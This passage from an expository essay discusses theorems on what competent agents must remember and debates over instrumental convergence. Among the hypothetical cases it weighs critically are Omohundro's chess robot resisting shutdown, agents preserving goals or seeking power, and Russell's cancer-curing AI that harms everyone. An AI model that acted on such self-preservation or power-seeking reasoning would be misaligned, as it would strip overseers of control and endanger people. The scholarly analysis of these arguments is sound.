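The last condition is hard to meet. Suppose the agent sometimes passes three agreeing signs instead of two, which raises the probability of the likelier door from about 0.94 to 0.985. The agent needs to store whether it passed two signs or three only if it might receive an offer between about 9.4 and 9.8. If offers of that size never occur, it can treat the two histories as the same without losing anything.

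Optimal play over enough games guarantees that we can calculate the posterior from the agent's memory, even without the third condition, limited storage. An agent with plenty of storage could record every sign in order, and its memory would then contain more than the posterior. The first condition is the hardest to accept, because evolved and trained agents are rarely optimal.

### What an agent's choices reveal

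Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume a limit on how often the agent fails, rather than assuming that it is optimal. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in. A world model here is an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The agent receives goals that may consist of several sub-goals in sequence, or of a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in a series of steps or else find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Richens and colleagues assume that for every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can see how the agent responds to different goals can then calculate a world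 model from its behaviour, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition occurs half the time and an agent achieves at least 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the limit is 0.24 at a depth of 11, 0.075 at 101 and 0.024 at 1,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore encode a more accurate model.

To extract the model, we give the agent either-or goals. Suppose a lever opens a gate 70 per cent of the time. Before pulling the lever ten times, the agent has to commit to the gate opening either at most k times or more than k times. When k is 6, "more than six" is the better commitment, with a probability of 0.65. When k is 7, "at most seven" is better, with a probability of 0.62. If the agent chooses well, it switches at seven, and we can infer that its behaviour is adapted to a lever that works about seven times in ten. The agent doesn't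 have to report a probability, and its designers don't have to have built in anything they would call a model.

The result does not extend to agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about a transition probability from an agent that is optimal at reaching goals in the next step, by constructing a policy that is optimal for such goals whatever that probability is. An agent that only has to pick the better of two levers may need to favour one, but it does not need to encode how often either works.

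In their experiment, they trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents were less reliable than the theorem assumes, and every one failed completely at some goals. The average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Nayebi later proved a version of the theorem that requires a limit only on the agent's average regret and also covers agents whose choices are partly random.

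These models describe how the environment works in general, not what happened earlier in the current episode. The agent can always see the current state, so it never has to remember a sign. In a trained network, the model still counts as memory under the broad definition, because past observations shaped the weights and the weights affect later actions. But a designer could have written the same model into the agent by hand. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

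They also suggest that the theorem could apply to evolution. An animal that had to succeed at long tasks without practising them, perhaps because failure could kill it, would need a world model. That model could also support imagination and, with some further structure, causal reasoning, so these abilities might have evolved without any special pressure from social life or an unpredictable food supply. However, the theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at a suitable range of long tasks, and a species that survives on a few fixed routines might never meet that condition.

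### Aliasing and regret

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must store if it can't see everything that matters. Nayebi partly answers this with a theorem about aliasing. A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and an agent aliases two different histories when it gives them the same memory state. It must then treat them alike.

In this theorem's set-up, the agent bets on the results of tests. After some history, it receives a test, which consists of a fixed sequence of actions and a possible result, such as opening the left door and finding the prize. The agent bets on whether the result will occur, the actions then take place, and the agent succeeds if its bet was right. The bet does not affect the environment. The agent's memory can be any function of its history, but its bets may depend on the history only through that memory.

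Let p be the probability of the result given the history, and let the margin m be the distance between p and one half. The better bet succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m. Nayebi expresses regret as a proportion of the best achievable success rate, so an agent that makes the worse bet with probability w has a regret of

w × 2m / (½ + m) = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

Suppose two histories end with the same observation, such as the view of the doors after a "left" sign and after a "right" sign, but the result has a probability of at least ½ + g after one history and at most ½ − g after the other. If the agent has the same memory state in both cases, it bets on the result with the same probability, b. It therefore bets on the less likely outcome with probability 1 − b in the first case and b in the second, and the average is one half for any b. This generalizes the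 argument about the memoryless agent at the two doors to any such pair of histories and any test.

To state the result for a whole range of tasks, we draw pairs of histories and tests at random. Let q be the probability that the agent's memory merges the two histories and the test calls for opposite bets by a margin of at least g. Then:

average regret ≥ q × c(g)/2, where c(g) = 4g/(1 + 2g)

Suppose the sign in the corridor is right 90 per cent of the time, so that g = 0.4 and c(g) is about 0.89. Each pair contains one history with a "left" sign and one with a "right" sign. One test in four is about whether the prize is behind the left door, and the others are about things unrelated to the sign. For an agent that remembers nothing of the sign, q is 0.25, so its average regret is at least 0.25 × 0.89/2, or about 11 per cent.

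On the tests about the prize, the agent is right half the time when it could have been right 90 per cent of the time, so its regret on them is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 44 per cent. These are a quarter of the tests, so its overall regret is 11 per cent even if it makes the best bet on all the others.

Any agent with an average regret below 11 per cent on these tests must therefore distinguish between the signs in at least some cases. If its regret is 2 per cent, it can merge them in no more than 18 per cent of pairs. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, Nayebi's doesn't assume that the agent is optimal or that its memory is as small as possible.

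However, an agent can satisfy the theorem while storing much less than a belief state. The left door is the best bet whether its chance of hiding the prize is 60 or 90 per cent, so the agent only needs to store which door is more likely to hide it. Nayebi proves that such simple bets do not, in general, reveal an agent's probabilities, even if the agent always bets optimally.

Richer bets do reveal these probabilities. Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the result and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning, and repeats the choice with K tickets whose chances are evenly spaced. If the average regret is δ, the mean squared error of the probabilities we infer is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten tickets and a regret of 1 per cent, the typical error is at most 0.15. With a single ticket, the limit is 0.5 even for a perfect agent, which is no better than always assuming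 a probability of one half. Like the offer of a sure 7 at the doors, the tickets make the best choice depend on how likely the prize is.

What an agent must store therefore depends on the range of tasks. If no test concerned the prize, q would be zero and the agent could forget the sign without doing worse. To draw conclusions about what an agent must encode, Nayebi also requires each of the two bets to be clearly better in a reasonable share of cases. This excludes evaluations that an agent could pass with a fixed habit.

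An agent that faces more varied tasks has to make more distinctions. For example, the same berries might be safe in one season and poisonous in another, with nothing about them to show the difference. To have low regret in both seasons, an agent has to keep track of which season it is in. Nayebi compares lasting variables like this one to the moods and bodily drives that affect many of an animal's decisions at once. The comparison is about how agents are organised, and Nayebi takes no position on whether they feel anything.

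Nayebi also considers two agents that face the same tests, have almost no regret and store only the distinctions the tests require. Their memories must be the same except for how the states are labelled, however differently the agents are built. This resembles Wentworth's conclusion, except that the agents may share only the confident bets, not the whole posterior.

### Two environments with the same fork

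Nayebi's agent bets after it is given a history selected by someone else. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that produces its own history by acting. This agent has to do well in several environments without being told which one it is in.

Their first theorem concerns two environments that share a bottleneck, a state that any sufficiently successful agent reaches with probability at least ρ. At the bottleneck, the good actions in one environment are all bad in the other, and a bad action lowers the expected payoff by at least a fixed amount, the value gap. The agent reaches the bottleneck after t steps, and a discount factor γ reduces the weight of a payoff with each step of delay. In each environment, the agent's expected payoff is within ε of the best possible.

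The corridor fits this description if we treat "prize on the left" and "prize on the right" as two environments. Suppose the walk to the doors takes ten steps, the discount factor is 0.99, the agent always arrives (so ρ is 1), and the correct door is worth 1 more than the wrong one. Suppose the agent's shortfall is at most 0.1 in either environment.

The proof first limits how often the agent can choose the wrong door. Choosing the wrong door lowers the reward by 1 at that time, which is worth 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.904, at the start. If the total shortfall is at most 0.1, the agent can choose the wrong door with a probability of at most 0.1/0.904, or about 0.11. The agent must therefore go left at least 89 per cent of the time when the prize is on the left, and at most 11 per cent of the time when it is on the right.

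The agent sees the same doors in both cases, and the same rule turns its memory into an action. The only thing that can produce a difference of 78 percentage points in its behaviour is a difference in its memory. Yamin and colleagues measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any set of memory states. It must be at least

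1 − 2ε/(ρ × γᵗ × value gap)

which is about 0.78 in this example. In other words, if both environments were equally likely and we could read the agent's memory at the doors, we could tell which environment it was in at least 89 per cent of the time.

The theorem requires some difference in memory as long as the shortfall is below half of 0.904, or about 0.45. An agent that picks a door by tossing a coin has exactly this shortfall, so in this example the theorem applies to every agent that does better than a coin toss in both environments.

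The argument wouldn't apply if one action were good enough in both environments. Suppose there were a third door that always hid a prize worth 0.95. An agent could take that door every time and fall short by only about 0.05, without knowing which environment it was in. So the agent has to remember only the differences between environments that affect what it should do.

Yamin and colleagues also prove that an agent's memory contains a model of how its actions change its surroundings if we can predict from the memory how valuable each action would be for a set of additional goals. Each of these goals tests what happens one step ahead, so the values already contain the relevant probabilities. Success at the original goals doesn't by itself guarantee such a memory, so this second theorem supports a weaker claim about necessity than the first.

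### Success with no apparent model

Many agents seem to manage without storing information. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described simple vehicles whose sensors drive their wheels directly, so they can steer towards a light without storing where it is. Researchers in artificial life, who study lifelike behaviour in simulations and machines, have built many other agents with no obvious internal model.

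In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) argue that even these agents have models, but in a sense that depends on an observer. The observer chooses a set of good joint states of the agent and its environment. The agent counts as a good regulator if this set contains a smaller set that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. For each state of the agent, the observer then attributes to the agent the belief that the environment is in one of the states that the smaller set pairs with that agent state.

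For example, suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. Once it is working normally, its heater is on only when the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and off only when the room is between 21 and 25. An observer can interpret the "on" state as a belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues prove that beliefs attributed this way always change consistently, meaning that after each action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every possibility that a careful reasoner starting from the old belief would still allow. The new belief may also include possibilities the reasoner would rule out, which amounts to forgetting.

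This theorem covers every good regulator, but the model it lets us attribute to a regulator may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state, so the belief we attribute to it never changes. A detective's state, by contrast, changes with each clue and rules out some of the suspects. The theorem applies to both, so being able to attribute a model to an agent doesn't show that the agent has stored anything.

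Nayebi's theorem and the first theorem of Yamin and colleagues do imply storage, but neither applies to the doorstop or the light-seeking vehicle. Both theorems concern situations in which an agent sees the same thing twice and has to act differently each time. The vehicle's current sensor readings determine which way it should turn, so it can succeed without remembering anything. Those readings would not be enough if it had to return to a light that had been switched off.

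An agent can also avoid such situations by changing what it will see later. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can interact with its surroundings directly instead of building a representation of them. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reply because it shows that a sufficiently general agent encodes a model of its environment even if nobody designed it to have one. But the theorem is about a model of how the environment works, so an agent can still leave the record of a particular event outside itself.

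The chalk line in the corridor is such a record. Nayebi compares histories that end with the same observation, and Yamin and colleagues compare visits to the same state. An agent with a chalk line sees different marks at the doors after a "left" sign than after a "right" sign, so neither proof requires its internal state to differ. The proofs require internal memory only when nothing the agent can observe when it decides carries the information.

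### Whether the agent has to look

None of these theorems is directly about seeking information. In Nayebi's, the agent doesn't choose what it observes, because the histories come from a fixed distribution and each test prescribes the agent's actions. But the theorem of Yamin and colleagues indirectly implies that an agent must sometimes seek information, because its memory can differ between two environments only if its experience has differed. In their simulated maze, for example, the trained agents' memories didn't indicate which hidden environment they were in when they first reached the fork, since nothing they had experienced by then depended on it. An agent that has to choose correctly the first time must therefore get its evidence before it chooses, and if the evidence isn't in its path, it has to go and find it.

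Suppose the ten-step corridor is dark, and the agent can give up 0.1 of its reward at the start to light a reliable sign. If it lights the sign, remembers it and chooses the correct door, it gets 0.1 less than an agent that knew from the beginning where the prize was. If it never lights the sign, it gets at least 0.45 less than that agent in one of the two environments, whatever rule it uses to pick a door. Any agent whose shortfall is below 0.45 in both environments must therefore light the sign at least some of the time.

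If the fee is 0.5, the consequence no longer follows. An agent that always pays the fee falls short by 0.5 and one that tosses a coin falls short by 0.45. No agent has a shortfall below 0.45 in both environments, so the theorem applies to no agent. This happens because Yamin and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy for each environment separately, and that policy goes to the correct door without looking. At even odds, decision theorists would also value the sign at 0.45. An agent must look at the sign to succeed only when the fee is less than the information is worth.

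A selection theorem shows that any agent that scores well enough must make a certain distinction, but selection may not produce such an agent. The small transformers that Ni and colleagues trained needed to step back and read the sign to succeed, but in long corridors they never learned to do so.

An agent can score well enough without wanting information. Training could have reinforced paying the fee as a habit, and the agent would still meet every condition of the proof. In the original corridor, where the sign is in the agent's path, even a clockwork car could succeed. A peg beside each sign could push the car's steering lever left or right, and the lever would stay there until the car reached the doors. The car would store the one bit that the task requires, even though it has no goals.

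## The instrumental convergence argument and its limits

The instrumental convergence argument is a prediction about what else an agent will pursue in order to reach its final goal. It applies to agents that have such a goal and can work out how to reach it, unlike the clockwork car, which stores what it needs without wanting anything.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which claims that AI systems with harmless goals would still behave harmfully unless their designers took great care. A lecture on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play while it is off, so it will try to stop anyone from turning it off. It will also try to acquire resources, improve its software and keep its goal from changing. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*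 (2016) puts several of these drives in the same form: if your goal is to play good chess and something would help you do that, you should try to get it.

The argument applies to information in two ways. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) notes that the robot would benefit from chess books and tutors, and so would want money to pay for them. In the lecture, Omohundro expects almost every such system to study itself closely, because a change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, so it should find out how it works before changing anything.

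We can set out the argument, with Bostrom's refinements, as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has a final goal and takes the actions it expects to serve that goal best.
2. For a wide range of final goals and situations, having a certain thing, such as computing power or information, makes success more likely.
3. The agent is intelligent enough to recognise this.
4. Getting the thing does not set the agent's goals back by more than having it would advance them.
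5. Therefore, agents with a wide range of final goals will probably pursue it.

Bostrom's statement of the thesis doesn't include the fourth premise. He writes that certain things are useful to agents, "implying" that agents are likely to pursue them. Most of the objections concern this inference.

Bostrom also objects to the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and may have to resist. People don't have a drive to file tax returns, but most file them because not filing would get in the way of their other aims.

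### Which information Bostrom expects agents to want

Bostrom lists five convergent goals: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He includes information under cognitive enhancement. An agent that makes better decisions is more likely to reach its goals, so Bostrom expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals.

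Here Bostrom does respect the fourth premise, by leaving out information that is useless to the agent or takes too much effort to collect or store. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Even inconsistent beliefs may not be worth correcting. A bookmaker can offer someone with inconsistent probabilities a set of bets that look good one by one but together guarantee a loss. Someone who never meets such a bookmaker, or never bets, loses little by staying inconsistent.

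Bostrom illustrates the point with the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock and attaches itself there permanently. It then digests part of its own brain, the cerebral ganglion, because an animal that can't move has less need for complex information processing.

The same reasoning applies to memory. Omohundro and Bostrom both say that an agent might delete part of its final goal if that part took up a lot of storage and was unlikely ever to matter. For example, if an agent only wanted to win at chess, and to win at draughts on one day in a thousand years, it might do best to delete the goal of winning at draughts.

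### Counting goals

The second premise refers to "a wide range" of goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) makes this phrase precise for environments where the agent can always see the current state. It models a goal as a reward function, which gives every state a number. An action tends to be optimal if it is the best action for most reward functions.

For example, an agent stands between two doors. The west door leads to a hall, from which the agent can go on to outcome A, B or C and stay there. The east door leads only to outcome D. We draw the agent's value for each outcome at random between 0 and 10, and assume the agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so going west is best for three goals in four.

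The result doesn't depend on how we draw the values. Any four different values, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways. D gets the highest value in six of these, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Roughly, suppose the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, with the states renamed. Then among the goals we can make by reshuffling the values, at least as many favour the first action as favour the second. The theorem applies to shutdown if we model it as a single state that the agent can never leave.

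They define the power of a state s as the average, over goals, of how well the agent can do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onwards, with later rewards discounted by γ. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. In the example, the hall's power is 7.5, the average of the highest of three random values between 0 and 10, and D's power is 5.

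The preference for the hall depends on how much the agent values later states. An agent that cared only about the next state would compare the hall itself with D, and would be equally likely to prefer either if we also drew the hall's value at random.

The preference does not depend on the agent choosing well. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorems to many other decision procedures, including any whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. In the small example, even an agent that always picked the worst outcome would go west for three goals in four, because the worst outcome is also in the hall three times in four. The preference therefore depends mainly on the number of outcomes on each side, and much less on the agent's intelligence.

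### Options without information

In this model the agent already knows how good each outcome is for its goal. If it doesn't, the hall is much less attractive. Suppose A, B, C and D are closed rooms, and the agent can't tell what is in any of them. The table gives the agent's average payoff.

| | One room to choose from | Three rooms to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never learns which is best | 5 | 5 |
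| Agent learns before it chooses | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that never learns which room is best has to pick one blindly, so three rooms are worth no more to it than one. If entering the hall took any effort, the agent should go east. Information about a single room is also useless if the agent has no other room to choose. The gain of 2.5 therefore requires both options and information. It also requires memory, because an agent that inspected all three rooms and then forgot what it saw would get only the values in the top row.

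Keeping options open would have some value to an agent that already had some reason to prefer one of them. But Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer fewer.

Turner and colleagues study optimal behaviour in an environment where the agent has nothing left to find out, so their result can't show whether agents will seek information. But if we add uncertainty, it implies that an agent that keeps its options open usually has a reason to find out which one is best.

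### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three claims: that certain things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals (*goal realisation*), that a wide range of agents would pursue these things (*goal pursuit*), and that they would do so to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded (*catastrophic goal pursuit*). Thorstad finds money useful for many purposes, but would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. An agent usually has several goals, and will not sacrifice all the others for something that helps with one.

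Gallow makes a similar point about the downsides of pursuing something useful. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Some reply that a superintelligent agent could get whatever it needed with few downsides. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't call the downsides small without assuming something about its desires. An agent that wants to deliver a pint of milk as soon as possible would treat even a short delay as a serious loss.

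It is also unclear what it means to make success "more likely". Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the instrumental convergence argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. For example, a robot is more likely to reach its destination with a map than without one, but the map may make no difference if the robot could follow a guide instead.

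The counting theorems also don't show that agents will pursue what is useful to them. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. In the example with two doors, suppose the east door led to nine ways of counting sheep instead of to D. Nine of the twelve outcomes would then be in the east, so going east would be best for three quarters of goals. If the theorems predicted behaviour, we could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

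One could reply that any sensible agent would value the nine ways of counting sheep about equally, so we should count them as one. But an agent might also value A, B and C equally, and then going west would be best for only half of all goals. A defender could say that the futures open to a working machine differ more than nine ways of counting sheep do. That is plausible, but it is an assumption about what agents care about, and the counting argument was supposed to work without any such assumption.

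Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the road or rob her may value helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the numbers would make robbery the better choice, but this doesn't mean the person nearly became a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more reshufflings that favour a crime, without making a crime much more likely. That likelihood depends on how the person acquired their values, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include learning or training.

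*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the thesis. Reshuffling goals can represent our ignorance of what an agent wants, even if no real process shuffles them. If seeking power serves most possible goals, designers need good evidence that training has produced a goal it doesn't serve, and Tarsney thinks that even a 50 per cent chance of failure would be more than enough to worry about. But Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have goals that are close to random. How much we can infer from the theorems about a particular agent therefore depends on how much we know about its training.

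### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random and asks what the agent would do. In the example, a superintelligent agent called Sia assigns a random value to each way the world could turn out. These values are independent of one another, and each has the same average and is as likely to fall above it as below it. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are.

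When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible result, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain result scores 1, and an act that gives two results equal chances scores 0.71. If Sia has one act with a certain result and two acts that each have two equally likely results, and its values follow a normal distribution, it chooses the certain act with a probability of about 37 per cent and each of the others with about 32 per cent, so it still usually chooses one of the less certain acts.

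Gallow finds two other biases. In many decisions, Sia is more likely to keep its desires than to change them, because if it keeps them, its later choices will suit them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the stronger claim that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Sia is also more likely to choose acts that could lead to further choices, for the same reason that the agent between the two doors tends to go west. This bias can be large, but it isn't a bias towards staying alive. Given a choice between a safe option that ends the game and Russian roulette with a chance of another choice, Sia would tend to play roulette.

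These biases do not clearly favour information. Gallow suggests that cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because an agent can't predict what it will choose once it is cleverer. We can apply the same measure to the corridor, with even odds and a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time. If the only results that matter are whether the agent read the sign and whether it got the prize, choosing a door without reading the sign scores 0.71 and following the sign scores 0.82, so reading leaves less to chance. But if the agent might also care which door it goes through, following the sign scores only 0.58, because the agent can't know beforehand which door that will be. So the direction of the bias depends on how finely we divide up the results.

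Reading the sign also gives the agent more possible plans, since it can respond differently to each reading. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow described this sort of conflict between a bias towards acts that open up more choices and a bias against unpredictable acts, and had no idea which would be stronger. Gallow also said that objections should target the way of distributing probabilities over Sia's desires. The independence assumption does look doubtful for the corridor, since most agents that want the prize would be about as happy to find it on the left as on the right.

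Gallow also describes a case in which Sia would give up paperclips to avoid information. Sia wants only paperclips, and tomorrow it can either hand over one paperclip or refuse. A predictor that is never wrong has studied Sia's program. If it predicted that Sia would hand one over, it has already given Sia 100 paperclips. Today, Sia can give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing the prediction.

If Sia follows evidential decision theory, it chooses the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand over the paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it has received the 100. If it does know, handing over the paperclip gives it no good news and loses it a paperclip, so it will refuse. Sia can foresee this, so it expects nothing if it hears the prediction and 100 − 1 − 90 = 9 paperclips if it pays 90 not to hear it. It therefore pays. If it could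 commit in advance to handing over the paperclip whatever it heard, it would expect 99 and have no reason to avoid the prediction.

Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, just as it doesn't cover the farmers' public forecast, because the predictor's behaviour depends on how Sia would react to the information.

### What remains true of information

Tarsney's defence includes an argument that free information can increase an agent's power and never reduces it. Tarsney represents a situation by the set of lotteries it makes available, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones. Free information never removes a lottery, because the agent can ignore the information, and it may add some.

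In the corridor, every agent that wants either to get the prize or to avoid it will prefer to see the sign if it is free. Without the sign, the agent gets the prize with a probability of 0.5 whichever door it takes. With a sign that is right 80 per cent of the time, it can choose any probability from 0.2 to 0.8. An agent that wants the prize does better by following the sign, and one that wants to avoid the prize does better by doing the opposite. Tarsney proves that every agent with a preference gains in this way whenever the new set of lotteries extends the old one in every direction. If it extends the old set only in some directions, a random agent is still more likely to choose the larger set, but it might gain nothing. The sign doesn't help when the odds are 90 to 10, because the agent can already choose any probability from 0.1 to 0.9 without it.

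Gallow objects that results like this are trivial, because almost any ability is worth having if it has no downside, including the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that the results also cover some cases with a downside, since any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would accept at least a small risk to reach a situation that extends its available lotteries in every direction.

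But an agent may accept only a small risk to get information. Suppose agents must take a walk to read the sign, and every agent values the walk at −1.5. Agents value the prize at anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely. Reading the sign raises the chance of success by 0.3, so only the half of agents that value the prize at more than 5 would take the walk, even though the information is useful to all of them.

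Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one of them, and chance then picks equally among the other three. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three of the outcomes does better in the first situation, where it is certain to get one of them, than in the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that likes only one outcome does better in the second, where its chance is one in two instead of one in three. Which situation gives an agent more power therefore depends on how many of the outcomes it likes.

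Blackwell's ordering of signals has the same kind of gap. Knowing that an agent will value information doesn't tell us whether it will want to know the floor or the side. The exception is an agent that could learn everything relevant to its choice, because no partial signal is worth more than that for any goal. Tarsney finds a similar exception for power. The thesis predicts most about agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things.

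Much of the dispute about catastrophe does not apply to information, because one agent often gains power at another's expense, whereas two agents can usually use the same information. An agent may still do great harm to find something out. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad thinks advanced systems are unlikely to make such a mistake, partly because OpenAI's language model GPT-4o rejected the plan when asked about it. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how an agent will behave while carrying out a task.

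### Selection instead of reasoning

The first and third premises describe an agent that has a goal and recognises what would help it achieve that goal. The sea squirt's larva presumably does neither, yet it stops maintaining its ganglion at about the time a good reasoner would, when the ganglion has become a waste of energy. Selection can therefore sometimes produce the behaviour that the argument predicts, even in an organism that doesn't satisfy those two premises.

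For selection to favour getting information, designs must differ in whether they get it, getting it must improve their score even after subtracting what the agent gives up to get it, and higher-scoring designs must become more common. None of this requires the agent to have a final goal, so we don't have to draw goals at random or decide how to count outcomes. Instead, different selection criteria converge, since selection for finding food, mates or reward can favour the same habit of reading and remembering an informative sign.

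However, selection responds only to situations that the designs actually meet. Omohundro argues that evolution and economic competition remove only the irrational behaviour that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas an AI system that examined its own design could consider every possible weakness. Tarsney doubts the more general idea that optimisation makes every agent maximise expected utility.

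Suppose, for example, that a prize worth 10 is behind either the left or the right door of a corridor. In grey corridors, each side is equally likely. In white ones, the prize is on the left nine times in ten. A sign gives the correct side 80 per cent of the time, but going to read it lowers the payoff by 1. All the designs make good use of what they know when choosing a door, but one always reads the sign and the other never does.

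Reading gains 2 on average in a grey corridor and loses 1 in a white one. If a fraction f of corridors are grey, the design that always reads does better by 2f − (1 − f), or 3f − 1, so selection favours it only if more than a third of corridors are grey. If 40 per cent are grey, it takes over and wastes effort in the other 60 per cent. If 30 per cent are grey, reading disappears, even though it would be worthwhile in every grey corridor.

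An agent that could calculate the value of the sign would read it only in grey corridors. With 40 per cent of corridors grey, it would gain an average of 0.8 per corridor, compared with 0.2 for the design that always reads. Selection could produce the same behaviour if a design appeared that read the sign only when the walls were grey. This design wouldn't need to calculate anything, but it would have no rule for blue corridors.

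Selection can therefore explain why agents pursue useful information, if "pursue" means only that an agent reliably gets the information in situations like those it was selected in. It doesn't support Bostrom's prediction that agents will seek useful information in situations that are new to them. Selection across more varied situations comes closer to supporting it. If the sign were in a different place each time, selection would favour designs that could find signs wherever they were, and these would also do well in many new corridors.

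### How much information is enough

An agent that needs some information doesn't necessarily have a reason to keep collecting it. In the hall with three closed rooms, an agent that inspects none of them can expect a payoff of 5. Inspecting one room raises this by 1.25, because the agent can take that room if it is above average and another if it isn't. Inspecting a second room adds 0.83, and inspecting the third adds 0.42, which brings the expected payoff to 7.5. If each inspection lowered the payoff by 1 and the agent had to decide in advance how many to make, it would make only one.

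The value of information to an agent also has an upper limit, which is the difference between the payoff it can expect now and the payoff it could expect if it knew everything relevant. In the corridor with even odds and a prize worth 10, this limit is 5.

Bostrom nevertheless describes how an agent with a modest goal could keep gathering information forever. The agent wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that they all meet the specification, so it keeps checking them and acquires more resources for further checks.

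Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of having made a mistake, each independent check finds a mistake nine times in ten if there is one, and the agent can correct any mistake it finds. If success is worth 1, the first check is worth 0.009. If that check finds nothing, the second is worth about 0.0009, and if that finds nothing either, the third is worth about 0.00009. An agent that loses 0.0005 of expected utility with each check will make two and stop. It would keep checking forever only if checking took nothing away from its goals and, as Bostrom specifies, no other action had a higher expected utility.

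Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without serious rivals might come close to meeting these conditions. One self-copying spacecraft could eventually collect resources from much of the universe, so even tiny benefits might justify sending it. He also expects an agent to place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if its goals are nearly unlimited and it could become the first superintelligence. The upper limit on the value of information is very high for such an agent because it has so much to gain from better decisions. But he doesn't expect the same of agents that lack such technology or have equally powerful competitors, which may often find that further resources are not worth the investment.

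Gathering information always takes time and energy, so selection normally favours organisms that stop at some point. But the stopping point suits the conditions under which they were selected and may not suit others. Thorstad cites an artificial agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Likewise, an agent selected where information was scarce could keep collecting information that was no longer useful, without any of the reasoning that Bostrom attributes to the paperclip maker.

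## Population models of how much information fitness requires

Each agent in the grey and white corridors walked a separate one, so every generation contained both lucky and unlucky agents, and selection favoured the design with the highest average payoff. But a drought affects every plant in a desert at once. When a whole population shares its good and bad years, a type that leaves more offspring on average can lose to one that leaves fewer.

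Suppose one type of annual plant multiplies its numbers by 4 in good years and by 0.2 in bad ones, and the two kinds of year are equally common. The average multiplier is 2.1, but a good year and a bad year together multiply its numbers by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, so it slowly dies out. A type that multiplies by 1.1 every year will replace it.

A population's total growth is the product of its yearly growth factors, so the logarithm of total growth is the sum of the yearly logarithms. Over many years, the type whose yearly factor has the highest average logarithm almost always becomes the most numerous. This average is the long-run growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, each unit of growth rate is one extra doubling per year, so we can measure growth in bits and compare it directly with information.

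### Wet years and dry years

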